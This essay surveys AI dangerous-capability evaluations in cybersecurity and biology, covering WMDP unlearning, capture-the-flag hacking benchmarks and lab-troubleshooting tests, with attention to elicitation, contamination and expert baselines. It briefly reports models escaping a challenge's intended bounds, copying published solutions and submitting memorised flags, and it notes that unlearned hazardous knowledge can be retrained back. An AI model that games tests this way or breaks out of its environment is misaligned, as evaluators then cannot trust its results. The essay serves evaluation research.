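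These numbers call for caution because the hazardous biology texts used for the retraining included the papers from which the team had written the WMDP questions. The texts did not include the questions themselves, but they were an unusually good guide to what the questions would cover. The method also removed too much knowledge. With an earlier version, Yi-34B's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 56.6% to 27.7%, so the model lost ordinary virology along with the hazardous kind.

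This loss of ordinary virology also weakens one argument for WMDP as a proxy. Li and colleagues found that unlearning lowered scores on a private set of more dangerous biology questions too, and took this as evidence that WMDP tracks the more dangerous knowledge. But a method that removes introductory virology would probably lower scores on any virology test, whether or not WMDP was a good proxy for the private questions.

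A low score after unlearning may also be temporary. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the altered models' activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts to bring the knowledge back also failed, though they tried it on just two questions. But a small model treated with the earlier version of the method recovered its performance on the cybersecurity questions after they trained it further on computer security text. A company that keeps control of its model can prevent or monitor such retraining, but anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it. For an open model, a WMDP score near 25% at release therefore offers little assurance about what the model will know later.

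## Entry-level capture-the-flag challenges

A capture-the-flag challenge requires a model to carry out a task, and guessing earns almost nothing because the flag is a string of text rather than one of four listed answers. A high score is therefore better evidence of ability than a high score on a multiple-choice test like WMDP. But a low score turned out to be much weaker evidence of inability than it first seemed, because results depended heavily on the software and prompts that testers used with the model.

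### How a model attempts a challenge

The model's isolated Linux machine is usually a container, a disposable system walled off from the computer that runs it. Yang and colleagues used containers for InterCode-CTF because some commands a hacker might type would permanently damage a real system. A program called a harness passes the model's commands to the machine and returns the output until the model submits a flag or runs out of rounds, and partial progress earns no credit.

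The limit on rounds can decide whether a model solves a challenge. Suppose a beginner's challenge supplies a file called notes.txt that is really a compressed archive containing another archive, and so on for six layers, with the flag in the innermost one. A model that checks the type of each file and then unpacks it needs 12 commands, but the original InterCode-CTF set-up allowed only 10 rounds. A model that writes a short script to unpack every layer finishes in two or three. The first model fails the challenge even though it may understand archives as well as the second.

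Feedback from the machine also makes a large difference. When Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on database queries, it succeeded on 9.1% of them with a single try and on 73.7% when it could see the output and try again for up to ten rounds. Weaker models couldn't always use this feedback. According to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), the small open model Vicuna-13B struggled to interact with InterCode's harness consistently, so its failures may reflect trouble with the harness as much as a lack of hacking knowledge.

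### InterCode-CTF from 29% to 95%

Yang et al. (2023), in *Language Agents as Hackers*, collected and checked the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks by hand. GPT-4 solved 40 of them. They concluded that language models had rudimentary knowledge of cybersecurity but could not complete multi-step tasks "out-of-the-box".

Google DeepMind then used the set to test its Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities. Phuong and colleagues reported in March 2024 that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks, usually given as 29%. The largest version did only marginally better than Lemur-70B-Chat, an open model from Salesforce, according to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*. Google's general report on the models, *Gemini* (2023), had already noted that the stronger versions could solve various entry-level hacking challenges, but that every version struggled with longer exploration and planning.

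In September 2024, Abramovich and colleagues reported a score of 72 out of 100 using EnIGMA, a harness with interactive tools that let a model keep a session open with another program. That December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%) without such tools. They declared the test saturated in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024).

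The three percentages come from different sets of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues left out 12 tasks that relied on web resources no longer available, two that required the model to see images, and one whose stored flag no longer matched the website it came from. If those 15 tasks counted as failures, the Palisade score would be 81 out of 100. That would still be clearly better than EnIGMA's score, by nine points instead of 23, and far above Gemini's.

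The remaining 85 tasks also cover hacking unevenly. Of these, 29 test general skills, 26 reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does), 15 cryptography and 12 forensics (recovering information hidden in files). Only three involve attacking a website or a running program, which is what most people would think of as hacking, so a score of 95% on this set is very little evidence that a model can do it.

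### What each change added

Turtayev and colleagues used four OpenAI models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the reasoning model o1-preview. In their first set-up, which was close to the original, the model had ten rounds and was shown only its last five commands and the first 500 characters of each command's output. With one attempt per task, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks, GPT-4 solved 40, and o1-preview solved 49.

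When the researchers allowed ten attempts, GPT-4o rose to 43 tasks and GPT-4 to 53, which put GPT-4 ahead of o1-preview with one attempt. They gave o1-preview only one attempt because of the cost. Phuong and colleagues had noticed that a model often had the right next command among its candidates but did not rank it first, which helps explain the gain from extra attempts.

Turtayev and colleagues next repaired the harness. They let the model see its whole history, with up to 3,500 characters of each output. They raised the limit to 12 rounds because models often found a flag but ran out of rounds before submitting it. They also installed the tools that models had been trying to use and turned on structured output, which made GPT-4o reply in a fixed format that the harness could read reliably.

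The biggest single improvement came from ReAct, a published prompting method in which the model writes down a thought about the situation before each command. With ReAct and ten rounds, GPT-4o solved 83% of the tasks. The final design allowed 30 rounds and five attempts at each task. GPT-4o wrote the thoughts and commands, and in an added planning step, o1-preview wrote one plan partway through. A more elaborate method that explored several approaches in parallel did no better.

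To find out which parts mattered, Turtayev and colleagues changed one feature of the final design at a time.

| Version | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Final design | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra tools on the machine | 78 |
| Ten seconds per command instead of five minutes | 78 |
| 10 rounds instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original command format, without structured output | 73 |
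| GPT-4o-mini writes the thoughts and commands | 71 |

Differences of two or three tasks could easily be due to chance. The losses also can't be added together, because each version keeps all the other improvements, which may make up for the missing one.

In the second row, the design used only GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, and still solved 79 tasks, or 93%. The same model had solved 26 with the original set-up and one attempt. Better elicitation therefore accounts for most of the rise, so InterCode-CTF is a poor example of a test that reasoning models saturated.

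Reasoning training helped with the basic initial set-up, where o1-preview solved nearly twice as many tasks as GPT-4o. By the end, there was hardly any room left for improvement. ReAct prompting may also have encouraged thinking before acting, a habit that o1-preview had learned in training.

Turtayev and colleagues cite a similar, earlier case. In June 2024 Project Zero, a security research team at Google, redesigned the harness for a set of Meta's hacking tests and raised the score on one type of task from 5% to 100%. But a standard method can raise scores on some tasks and lower them on others. When Yang and colleagues tried ReAct with the older model GPT-3.5, its success rate rose from 47.3% to 58.7% on database tasks but fell from 46.5% to 20.5% on command-line tasks. A developer therefore has to try several methods before relying on a low score, and even then someone else may find a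 better one within weeks.

### Flags the models may have memorised

The Palisade result was so much higher than earlier ones that Turtayev and colleagues suspected contamination. An agent built on GPT-3.5 had sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other tasks. In another case, an agent visited a web address that appears only in a different task and retrieved that task's flag.

They checked by asking an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two rounds. They took this as a sign that the tasks were straightforward, though an agent could submit a memorised flag just as quickly. They concluded that OpenAI's models had probably seen part of the set in training, which might explain why GPT models started from a higher score than Gemini.

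Memorised flags can't account for much of the 95%. Even if the final design solved all nine of those tasks, it also solved 72 of the other 76, which is still 95%. The check would not detect a model that remembered a task's method from a published solution, because that model would still have to run the commands to get the flag, and its records would look much like those of a model that had worked the method out.

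### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI assembled more than 100 public challenges, which its in-house security expert sorted into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. Collegiate and professional challenges had to require at least two linked exploitation steps, and a model could not solve them by copying a textbook example. The table below gives pass@12 scores (at least one success in 12 attempts) for models that could not browse the web.

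| Model | System card | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| Deep research | February 2025 | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 89% | 68% | 59% |

OpenAI attributed the gains of o3 and o4-mini over earlier reasoning models to better use of tools and long attempts. Between the system cards for o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI also updated fewer than 10% of the challenges to fix bugs and startup problems. These faults may have slightly lowered o1's scores, which would explain a small part of the overall rise.

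These results also cast doubt on the claim by Turtayev and colleagues that language models had surpassed the high-school level in hacking. That same month, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 46% of OpenAI's own high-school challenges, given 12 attempts of up to 60 rounds each. OpenAI's challenges were probably harder, although weaker elicitation could also explain the difference. Neither group reported how well students do, so "high-school level" describes where the challenges come from or how an expert rated them, not a measured human score.

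The difficulty labels are imprecise at the upper levels too. In September 2024, o1-preview did slightly better on professional challenges than on collegiate ones. OpenAI explained that the professional set was much larger and more varied, and that most of the solutions were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. A challenge's level reflects the difficulty of the intended solution, which may not be the easiest one. In one case, a fault in the test set-up made a challenge impossible to solve as designed, and o1-preview obtained the flag by an unintended route outside the challenge itself.

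### Three scores for o1-preview

Anyone who looks up o1-preview's score on the high-school challenges will find three different numbers.

| What OpenAI reported | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-final version, September 2024 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Final version, September 2024 | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| Figures in the o1 card, December 2024 | 50% | 25% | 16% |

The first two rows come from the same system card. OpenAI ran its main tests on a nearly finished version of the model, then noted that the final version did better. The third row comes from the o1 card, where OpenAI said the results differed slightly from the earlier ones because of "updated evaluation methodology". The collegiate score rose from 0% to 25%, which is more than a slight difference, and OpenAI did not explain what had changed.

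It is fairer to compare o1's score of 46% with o1-preview's 50% than with its earlier 26.7%, because OpenAI presented the 46% and 50% figures together. By that comparison, o1 did slightly worse, which OpenAI attributed largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. The 26.7% figure would instead suggest rapid progress in three months. Since a new method raised o1-preview's score from 26.7% to 50%, differences of ten or fifteen points between system cards are weak evidence of a change in ability. The rise from o1 to o3 is far larger than that at every level.

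### What web access did to the scores

With web access, deep research scored higher at all three levels, but in many attempts it found crucial steps, or the flag itself, in published solutions. Removing those attempts left some challenges with fewer than 12 valid ones, so OpenAI used single-attempt success rates to measure the effect of the removal.

| Level | Pass@12 without browsing | Pass@12 with browsing | Single attempts with browsing | Single attempts, after removing contaminated ones |
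|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The correction removed about 40% of the apparent success on professional challenges and left the success rates at all three levels within the margin of error of the rates without browsing. OpenAI concluded that browsing had mostly helped the model find answers and may not have improved its hacking at all.

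Removing attempts can distort a success rate in either direction. If the model searched for a solution only when it was stuck, the remaining attempts would be the easier ones, and the corrected rate would be too high. If it looked at hints for challenges it would have solved anyway, the correction would discard real successes, and the rate would be too low. The corrected rates closely matched the rates without browsing, which suggests that neither effect was large or that they roughly cancelled out.

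Contaminated attempts are less of a problem when a developer is trying to show that a model falls below a threshold, because they make the model look more capable than it is. OpenAI included them in its highest estimate for deep research, and the model still fell below the cutoff for High. The Medium rating didn't depend on them, since the model met that indicator without browsing. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI plotted only results without web access, because a model that can browse can look up the answers.

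### Which scores affected decisions

OpenAI's high-school challenges came close to saturation, with o3 at 89%, but the people making release decisions probably lost nothing useful as a result. The footnote that excluded these challenges from risk evaluations of o1-preview also appears in the system cards for o1 and o3-mini. According to the footnote, OpenAI had waived the requirement for non-trivial exploitation for these challenges, which is probably why it excluded them. The system cards for deep research and o3 omit the footnote, and by then most of the high-school challenges did meet the requirement, so they may have gained some role later. Still, when OpenAI explained why o3 was below High, it cited the professional challenges and its tests on simulated networks, not the high-school challenges.

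The collegiate and professional scores had more influence on OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings. o1 solved 13% of the challenges at each of those levels, and OpenAI rated it Low. Less than three months later, deep research solved about half and became the first model OpenAI rated Medium in this category.

The saturation of entry-level tasks mattered more to Google DeepMind, because it had used InterCode-CTF in its dangerous capability evaluations. Turtayev and colleagues urged testers to move to harder task sets. Some already existed, such as the 40 tasks from professional competitions that Zhang, Perry and colleagues published in *Cybench* in August 2024.

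OpenAI released deep research despite the Medium rating, as its policy allowed, and argued that the model did not pose a significant risk to the public, partly because these challenges are much easier than real attacks. A contestant works on one well-defined task, gets a hint about how to approach it, and knows that there is a flaw to find. A real attacker has to pick out the important weaknesses among many unimportant ones, link several of them over a long operation, and avoid detection. This is a reasonable argument against treating a high score as proof of danger, but it also means that even a perfect score would have left OpenAI unsure whether a model could carry out a real attack.

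## Laboratory protocol and troubleshooting tests

In September 2024, OpenAI argued that o1-preview could not enable a non-expert to create a biological weapon because the work requires hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace. OpenAI repeated the argument for o3-mini four months later, but wrote that models could not "yet" replace those skills. A month after that, OpenAI left the argument out of its summary of deep research's biological risk.

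Language models can't do physical lab work, so OpenAI used written questions to estimate how much laboratory skill a model could supply. Some were about why an experiment had failed, and others were about what an experienced scientist would know to do differently or how to carry out a stage of an attack. By the end of 2024, models outscored most experts on some of these tests. On another, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still scored below the median expert in June 2026.

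### ProtocolQA as a multiple-choice test

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, wrote ProtocolQA as part of LAB-Bench. Each question OpenAI used presents a common published protocol with a serious error added, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. In September 2024, GPT-4o chose the right option on 57.4% of OpenAI's 108 questions, counting its most frequent answer over 32 attempts. The near-final o1-preview scored 73.1%. The final version scored 81%, or about 25 more correct answers than GPT-4o, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

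OpenAI's card gave no expert score for the multiple-choice version, so readers could not tell from the card alone whether 81% was better or worse than a working scientist would do. The test also could not have measured another gain of the same size, which would have taken the score past 100%.

OpenAI ran LAB-Bench's cloning questions at the same time, and the reasoning models did no better on them than GPT-4o. Molecular cloning means inserting a piece of DNA into a carrier molecule that cells will copy. GPT-4o, o1-mini and the version of o1-preview without the additional safety training each answered 13 of the 33 questions correctly (39.4%), while the near-final launch version of o1-preview answered 12. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement, but a gain as large as the one on ProtocolQA would have meant about eight more correct answers.

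Time to think evidently did not help with every kind of laboratory question. Planning a cloning experiment requires tracking DNA sequences exactly, which scientists normally do with software, so the models may have needed better tools more than better reasoning. OpenAI dropped the cloning questions from its next system card, although models had far more room to improve on them than on ProtocolQA.

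### What removing the options changed

In December 2024, OpenAI reported results on a new short-answer version of the 108 ProtocolQA questions. It also gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's consensus answers scored 57%. Every card from January 2025 onward that states the consensus score gives it as 54%, which is about three questions lower, and OpenAI did not explain the difference.

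The models did much worse on the written version than on the multiple-choice one. OpenAI reported a written score of 23% for the launch version of o3-mini and described o1 and o1-preview as similar. Those two were eight points ahead of GPT-4o, which must have scored roughly 15%. o1-preview had scored 81% on the multiple-choice version, but its written score was only about half the median expert's.

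Guessing explains little of the drop from o1-preview's multiple-choice score to its open-ended score. If every question had four options, the usual correction for guessing would lower the multiple-choice score from 81% to about 75%, still more than 50 points above the open-ended score. Voting over 32 attempts probably also raised the multiple-choice score. Votes are hard to count among differently worded written answers, and in 2026 OpenAI reported open-ended scores for single attempts.

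The larger effect is probably that the answer options hint at where the fault lies. In the earlier invented example, gut bacteria fail to grow after a night at 4°C. Someone who sees "keep the plate at 37°C" among the choices only has to recognise that temperature matters. Without the choices, the same person might suggest fresh bacteria or a different nutrient, which are sensible things to try in a laboratory but would be marked wrong. A real protocol is also much longer than this example, so the faulty step is harder to spot.

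OpenAI called the open-ended version harder and more realistic, and it is certainly closer to what a struggling novice would ask. But it is still easier than real troubleshooting in some ways. The model receives an accurate account of what happened and can assume that the protocol contains a serious mistake. In a real lab, an experiment may fail for several small reasons, or the experimenter may have misread the result. On the other hand, a real user can ask follow-up questions and try a second suggestion if the first one fails.

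Even when 19 experts pooled their answers, they missed almost half the questions, perhaps because the questions are very hard or because the answer key accepts only one fix where several would work. If the key were too narrow on a third of the questions, even an excellent scientist could score only about 67%, and a model at 37% would be more than halfway to that maximum.

### Open-ended scores from 2025 to 2026

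In February 2025, deep research scored 28% on the open-ended questions with web access and 27% without it, the highest results up to then. The original multiple-choice questions are public, so a model with web access could find the removed options and perhaps the answers. OpenAI took the small difference between the scores as a sign that this contamination had little effect.

Two months later, a model passed one of the expert baselines for the first time. The helpful-only version of o3 scored 43% with web access, while the median expert scored 42%. OpenAI reported that every other version of o3 and o4-mini scored below the median, and warned that online discussion of the test might have contaminated the results. The lead was one question out of 108, and the margin of error at that score is about ±9 points.

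In the system card for ChatGPT agent, published in July 2025, OpenAI explained that further work to remove contamination had lowered o3's result, and that all models were now below the median. For GPT-5 in August, OpenAI described its procedure for tests with web access. It blocked results from a list of websites, used a classifier to flag possible cheating, and had people review every flagged attempt. ChatGPT agent remained the highest-scoring model but was still below both baselines.

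The revision to o3's score shows why each model has to be tested both with and without browsing. Browsing barely helped deep research, but that did not mean it would have no effect on o3, which also searched the web.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compared models only with the 54% consensus, and all of them scored below it. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.5 in April. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave exact scores in June. It covers a version of GPT-5.5 that has extra training in the life sciences and is available only to approved organisations.

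| Model | Result reported | Open-ended ProtocolQA |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, launch version | January 2025 | 23% |
| Deep research, with web access | February 2025 | 28% |
| o3, helpful-only, with web access | April 2025 | 43%, later lowered to below 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | June 2026 | 36.7% |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | June 2026 | 36.4% |

GPT-5.5 still scored about five points below the median scientist. It scored nine points above deep research, but with 108 questions that gap could be due to chance.

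The three scores from June 2026 are nearly identical, which is surprising given how the models differ. GPT-5.5 Pro uses roughly ten times as much computing power as GPT-5.5 to answer. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on additional biology and taught it not to refuse sophisticated questions in the field. Neither change helped, so refusals are unlikely to be lowering GPT-5.5's score. The extra training did raise scores from 55.8% to 63.2% on Labwork Bench, OpenAI's unpublished test of how changes to real protocols affect the results.

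The pattern resembles what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, in which the best models get similar scores, well below the maximum. The cause could be a narrow answer key or a gap in knowledge that all three models share because they have a common origin. If the answer key is the cause, the models may be better at troubleshooting than their scores suggest, and a developer that cited the 37% score as reassurance would be relying on a flaw in the test.

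OpenAI did not rely on it. In July 2025, when the company began treating ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk as a precaution, every model scored below the median expert on these questions.

### BioLP-Bench

BioLP-Bench, another public test, also asks for short written answers about what went wrong with a protocol, but models caught up with experts on it almost immediately. The published expert average is 38.4%. In December 2024, OpenAI reported 36% for o1-preview and 33% to 34% for two versions of o1. Its figures imply a score of about 20% for GPT-4o. In January 2025, o3-mini reached the expert average, and in February OpenAI wrote that o3-mini and all later models had exceeded it.

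o3-mini matched experts on BioLP-Bench, but in the same month it scored only about half as high as the median expert on open-ended ProtocolQA. Either result alone would give readers the wrong impression of how models compared with scientists.

One reason for the difference may be that BioLP-Bench's 800 questions come from only 11 protocols, or about 73 questions per protocol. If the questions were independent, a score of 36% would have a margin of error of about ±3 points. But questions about the same protocol are likely to be similarly difficult, and if a model tended to get all of a protocol's questions right or all of them wrong, the margin would approach ±28 points. The true margin lies somewhere in between, so o1-preview's small shortfall against the experts in December may have been due to chance.

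OpenAI considered ProtocolQA more diverse and better verified than BioLP-Bench, which it included for context. It also presumed that BioLP-Bench was contaminated because the test is public, although web access changed the score of deep research's launch version by only two points. By April 2025, after only a few months of use, BioLP-Bench was no longer among the biology tests in OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini.

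### The tacit-knowledge questions

OpenAI's unpublished multiple-choice set, written with Gryphon Scientific, covers all five stages of creating a biological threat and focuses on points where a lack of tacit knowledge would stop someone. The writers intended some answers to be available only to people who work in the field or could track down the scientists behind a paper, and others only to people who had tried the protocol themselves.

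The first scores were surprisingly high for a test of tacit knowledge. In September 2024, GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, answered 66.7% correctly. The near-final launch version of o1-preview got the same score, and the version without the additional safety training got 69.1%. OpenAI published expert scores over the next few months, and GPT-4o's score was above both the median expert's (57%) and the 80th percentile (63%). Either much of this knowledge was less tacit than the question writers had hoped, or the answer options revealed some of it.

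Another OpenAI test, made up of 50 open-ended questions, suggests that the multiple-choice options mattered. The questions covered problems that virologists and molecular biologists had met in their careers and solved in ways not widely known. OpenAI found that the o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 points, a clearer improvement than on the multiple-choice set. OpenAI treated the result only as context, because it graded answers against an ideal response. In one published example, the model may suggest up to three ways to improve a disappointing step, but gets credit only if they include a particular handling action.

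Multiple-choice scores rose slowly after that. Deep research reached 68%, or 72% with web access. In April 2025, web access added seven points to the score of the launch version of o3 but did not improve o4-mini's. In August, OpenAI reported that o3 still had the highest score, ahead of GPT-5. No model had yet matched the experts' consensus score of 80%.

By March 2026, whether a model had passed 80% depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Some newer models declined to answer certain questions or answered them only partly for safety reasons. OpenAI therefore published two scores, one giving these responses no credit and one counting them all as correct. GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored above 80% only when these responses counted as correct. Their true ability lies between the two scores, because they would probably get some of those questions right and others wrong.

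In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%, just above the consensus. The June scores were 78.3% for GPT-5.5 and 81.1% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI does not say how many questions are in the set. With 100 questions, the margin of error would be about ±8 points, and none of the three scores would clearly differ from 80%.

In the June card, OpenAI also renamed the test from "Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting" to "Biorisk knowledge". The new name seems more accurate for a set of questions on which GPT-4o had outscored most experts.

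### How the baseline changes the verdict

The date when models "overtook the experts" at practical biology varies by more than a year between these tests, and even within one of them.

| Test | Expert baseline | First model reported above it |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit-knowledge set | Median, 57% | GPT-4o, before OpenAI published the baseline |
| Tacit-knowledge set | 80th percentile, 63% | GPT-4o, before OpenAI published the baseline |
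| BioLP-Bench | Average, 38.4% | o3-mini, early 2025 |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | Median, 42% | o3 with web access, April 2025, later withdrawn |
| Tacit-knowledge set | Consensus, 80% | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | Consensus, 54% | None by June 2026 |

The right baseline depends on the threat. If the worry is that a novice could use a model in place of an experienced colleague, the model should be compared with the median expert, and it can be dangerous well before it matches a panel's consensus score. That score is more relevant to whether a model could replace a whole team of specialists.

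Models and experts should also be scored the same way. OpenAI scored models on the tacit-knowledge set by voting over 32 attempts, but the median expert answered alone, so comparing the two favors the model. The expert consensus is a closer match, but not an exact one, because scientists can fill gaps in each other's knowledge, while 32 attempts by one model share the same gaps.

### Long-form questions and comparisons with experts

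The long-form biological questions came closest to covering what an attacker would need to know. They required written answers about each of the five stages named by OpenAI: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote detailed scoring guides, and a version of o1-preview without the additional safety training marked the answers. OpenAI checked the marking against a trusted biosecurity expert's judgement and adjusted the guides in response.

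In September 2024, o1-preview was therefore marking its own answers, and a model may give higher marks to responses that resemble its own. OpenAI kept the same marker until at least August 2025, when it marked answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model. With a detailed guide, marking requires less knowledge of biology, but the marker could still reject a correct answer that the guide's writers had not foreseen.

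In OpenAI's comparisons between models and experts, each evaluator saw a model's answer and a human's answer to the same question, and chose the better one based on how accurate it was, how easy it was to understand and how easy it would be to carry out in a laboratory. OpenAI picked the human answers at random from the three highest-scoring responses that experts with internet access had given in an earlier study, and adjusted their formatting so that style would not decide the outcome. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won, so 50% means a tie with the experts. All the models were versions without the additional safety training.

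| Model | Accuracy | Understanding | Ease of carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
| o1-preview | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| o1 | 75% | 69% | 80% |

GPT-4o was about as accurate as these strong human answers, and o1-preview beat them in 72% of comparisons. These results are better evidence of a gain from reasoning than the tacit-knowledge scores, and the human answers were better than an average expert's. OpenAI later found that o3-mini did better than o1 on all three measures.

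But a win rate doesn't measure whether the winning answer would work. If both answers omit an essential step, one of them still wins. The evaluators also read the procedures but didn't try them before judging how easy they would be to carry out. The smaller o1-mini beat o1-preview on ease but only tied with the experts on understanding, so its procedures may have looked easy partly because they left out detail.

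The six biologists who worked with o1-preview for a week used it to answer the long-form questions. All six said it was significantly useful beyond what the internet offered and sped up their searches. Two said it gave them information they would not have found online. They also reported invented citations and trouble with the details of very long protocols. OpenAI published their opinions but not their scores, so the exercise does not show how much better their answers became.

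The results looked much less impressive on the scoring guides. o1-preview and o1 did well on the four stages of physical work but poorly on ideation. In February 2025, the version of deep research without the additional safety training scored above 20% on all five stages. OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation, as it had for o3-mini and would again for o3 and o4-mini in April.

OpenAI seems to have wanted the test to show only whether a model could put together information relevant to a biological attack, and it concluded that the models could. Higher scores would not have changed that conclusion. They might have shown how much the information was improving, which matters to someone with little training. But the levels OpenAI mentioned, a pass rate above 20% or double GPT-4o's, did not indicate how much further improvement would be worrying. OpenAI still ran the questions on GPT-5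 in August 2025 but had removed them from its list of biology tests by March 2026.

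## Harder biology tests measured against experts

In 2025, developers began using biology tests on which experts get most of the questions wrong. On the best known of these, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), virologists average 22.1%, which leaves plenty of room to compare models that outscore a typical virologist. But by August 2025, reasoning models had passed the expert scores on several of these tests, so developers could not cite the results as evidence that their models knew less than experts.

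### How to make an expert baseline

A test of this kind needs one group of specialists to write the questions, another to review them, and a third to take the finished test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic biological risks, had virologists with PhDs write and review the questions for VCT. It then recruited 36 virology experts to take the test.

Question writers try to use problems from their own laboratory work, because a model may have read anything that scientists have published. But answers based on unpublished experience are harder to check. If a question depends on a trick that only a few laboratories use, a reviewer from elsewhere may not know whether the answer is right, or whether the answer key is too narrow, as ProtocolQA's may be.

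The test conditions also affect the baseline. An expert with ten minutes and no internet access will usually score lower than the same expert with an hour and a search engine. If the baseline serves as a cutoff, strict conditions give an earlier warning, because a model will pass the lower score sooner. Generous conditions give a later warning but are closer to real work, where scientists can look things up. Either way, the model should work under conditions similar to the expert's.

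Many tests give each expert only the questions in their own field, which raises the expert baseline a lot. Suppose a virologist can answer 40% of the questions in her speciality and 10% of the rest, and her speciality makes up a fifth of the test. She would score 16% on the whole test but 40% on the questions in her speciality. Matching questions to experts prevents a model from outscoring them just because it covers more fields than any one person. But some experts then answer very few questions. On one SecureBio test, the only expert who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered just two.

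Finally, the tester has to reduce a range of expert scores to one cutoff. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the cutoff for VCT is 31%. SecureBio had found that an expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, and OpenAI rounded this up as a "conservative estimate" of the 80th percentile. A higher cutoff is less cautious, because a model has to score higher before the result counts as a warning. The rounding added only 0.2 points, but using the 80th percentile instead of the average added nine.

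OpenAI has also changed how it labels these numbers. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives 22.1% as the median expert's score on VCT, but a year later OpenAI called it the mean. OpenAI used to describe 54% on open-ended ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score and now describes it as the 80th percentile. The cutoffs are the same, but readers can't be sure what kind of expert a model has matched.

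### The Virology Capabilities Test

VCT covers practical work with viruses, such as isolating them, altering their genes and working out why an experiment failed. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and overtly hazardous material. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The test-taker must pick all the true ones.

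In the 2025 paper that introduced the test, OpenAI's o3 was the leading model with a score of 43.8%, about twice the average for virologists answering questions in their own areas of expertise, according to a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. o3 also outscored 94% of the virologists. The published averages suggest a similar share. If expert scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 22.1% and a 78th percentile of 30.8%, about 97% of experts would score below 43.8%.

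Because the virologists answered questions in their own fields, o3's lead can't be explained by its broader knowledge. But the test covered only written questions, and Chan and colleagues caution that the result does not establish that a model can take an experiment from start to finish.

Models kept improving modestly. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every virologist who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. A few months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Raw VCT scores can still separate future models, but comparisons with these 36 virologists can't show further gains because the best models already outscore all of them.

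The images do not seem to explain why the test is hard for people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI company that releases its models openly, gives an expert score of 21.1% on the questions without images, about the same as on the full test. The models that SecureBio tested in 2025 did slightly better without images. GPT-5, for example, scored 46.0% on the text-only questions and 41.4% on the full test.

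VCT has become the closest thing to a common standard in this area. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) say in *2025 in Review* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's tests in their system cards or risk policies. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the major developers share VCT through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The benchmark tracker TakeOverBench gave this as its reason for choosing the test, and its *Biological weapons development* page lists Opus 4.5 at 48%.

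Even so, small differences between developers' scores may not mean much. SecureBio says the test has 322 questions, OpenAI says it uses 350, and Reflection counts 279. The developers may be working with different versions or leaving out different questions.

A shared test makes models easier to compare, but mistakes in its answer key affect every developer's results. It also doesn't establish how much danger a given score represents. Mueller and Donoughe, who run SecureBio's AI work, call the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question.

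### Making the same questions harder

Before 2025, OpenAI used an easier form of VCT in which the model picked a single answer. Human experts averaged 40% on that form, and even GPT-4o scored higher. SecureBio then changed the scoring so that a response earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. OpenAI adopted the new form for GPT-5 on SecureBio's advice.

A harmless question in the new form might describe a pot of homemade yoghurt that has not set after eight hours, followed by four statements: adding the starter to milk at 70°C can kill the bacteria, keeping the pot in a fridge slows them down, more sugar would have made the yoghurt set, and skimmed milk never sets. The first two are true. Someone who ticks those two and the fourth judges three of the four statements correctly but gets no credit.

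The new form makes guessing almost worthless. Someone who ticks statements at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting a four-statement question right, and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten statements. It also magnifies differences in ability. If a test-taker judges each statement correctly with probability q, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting a question with m statements right is:

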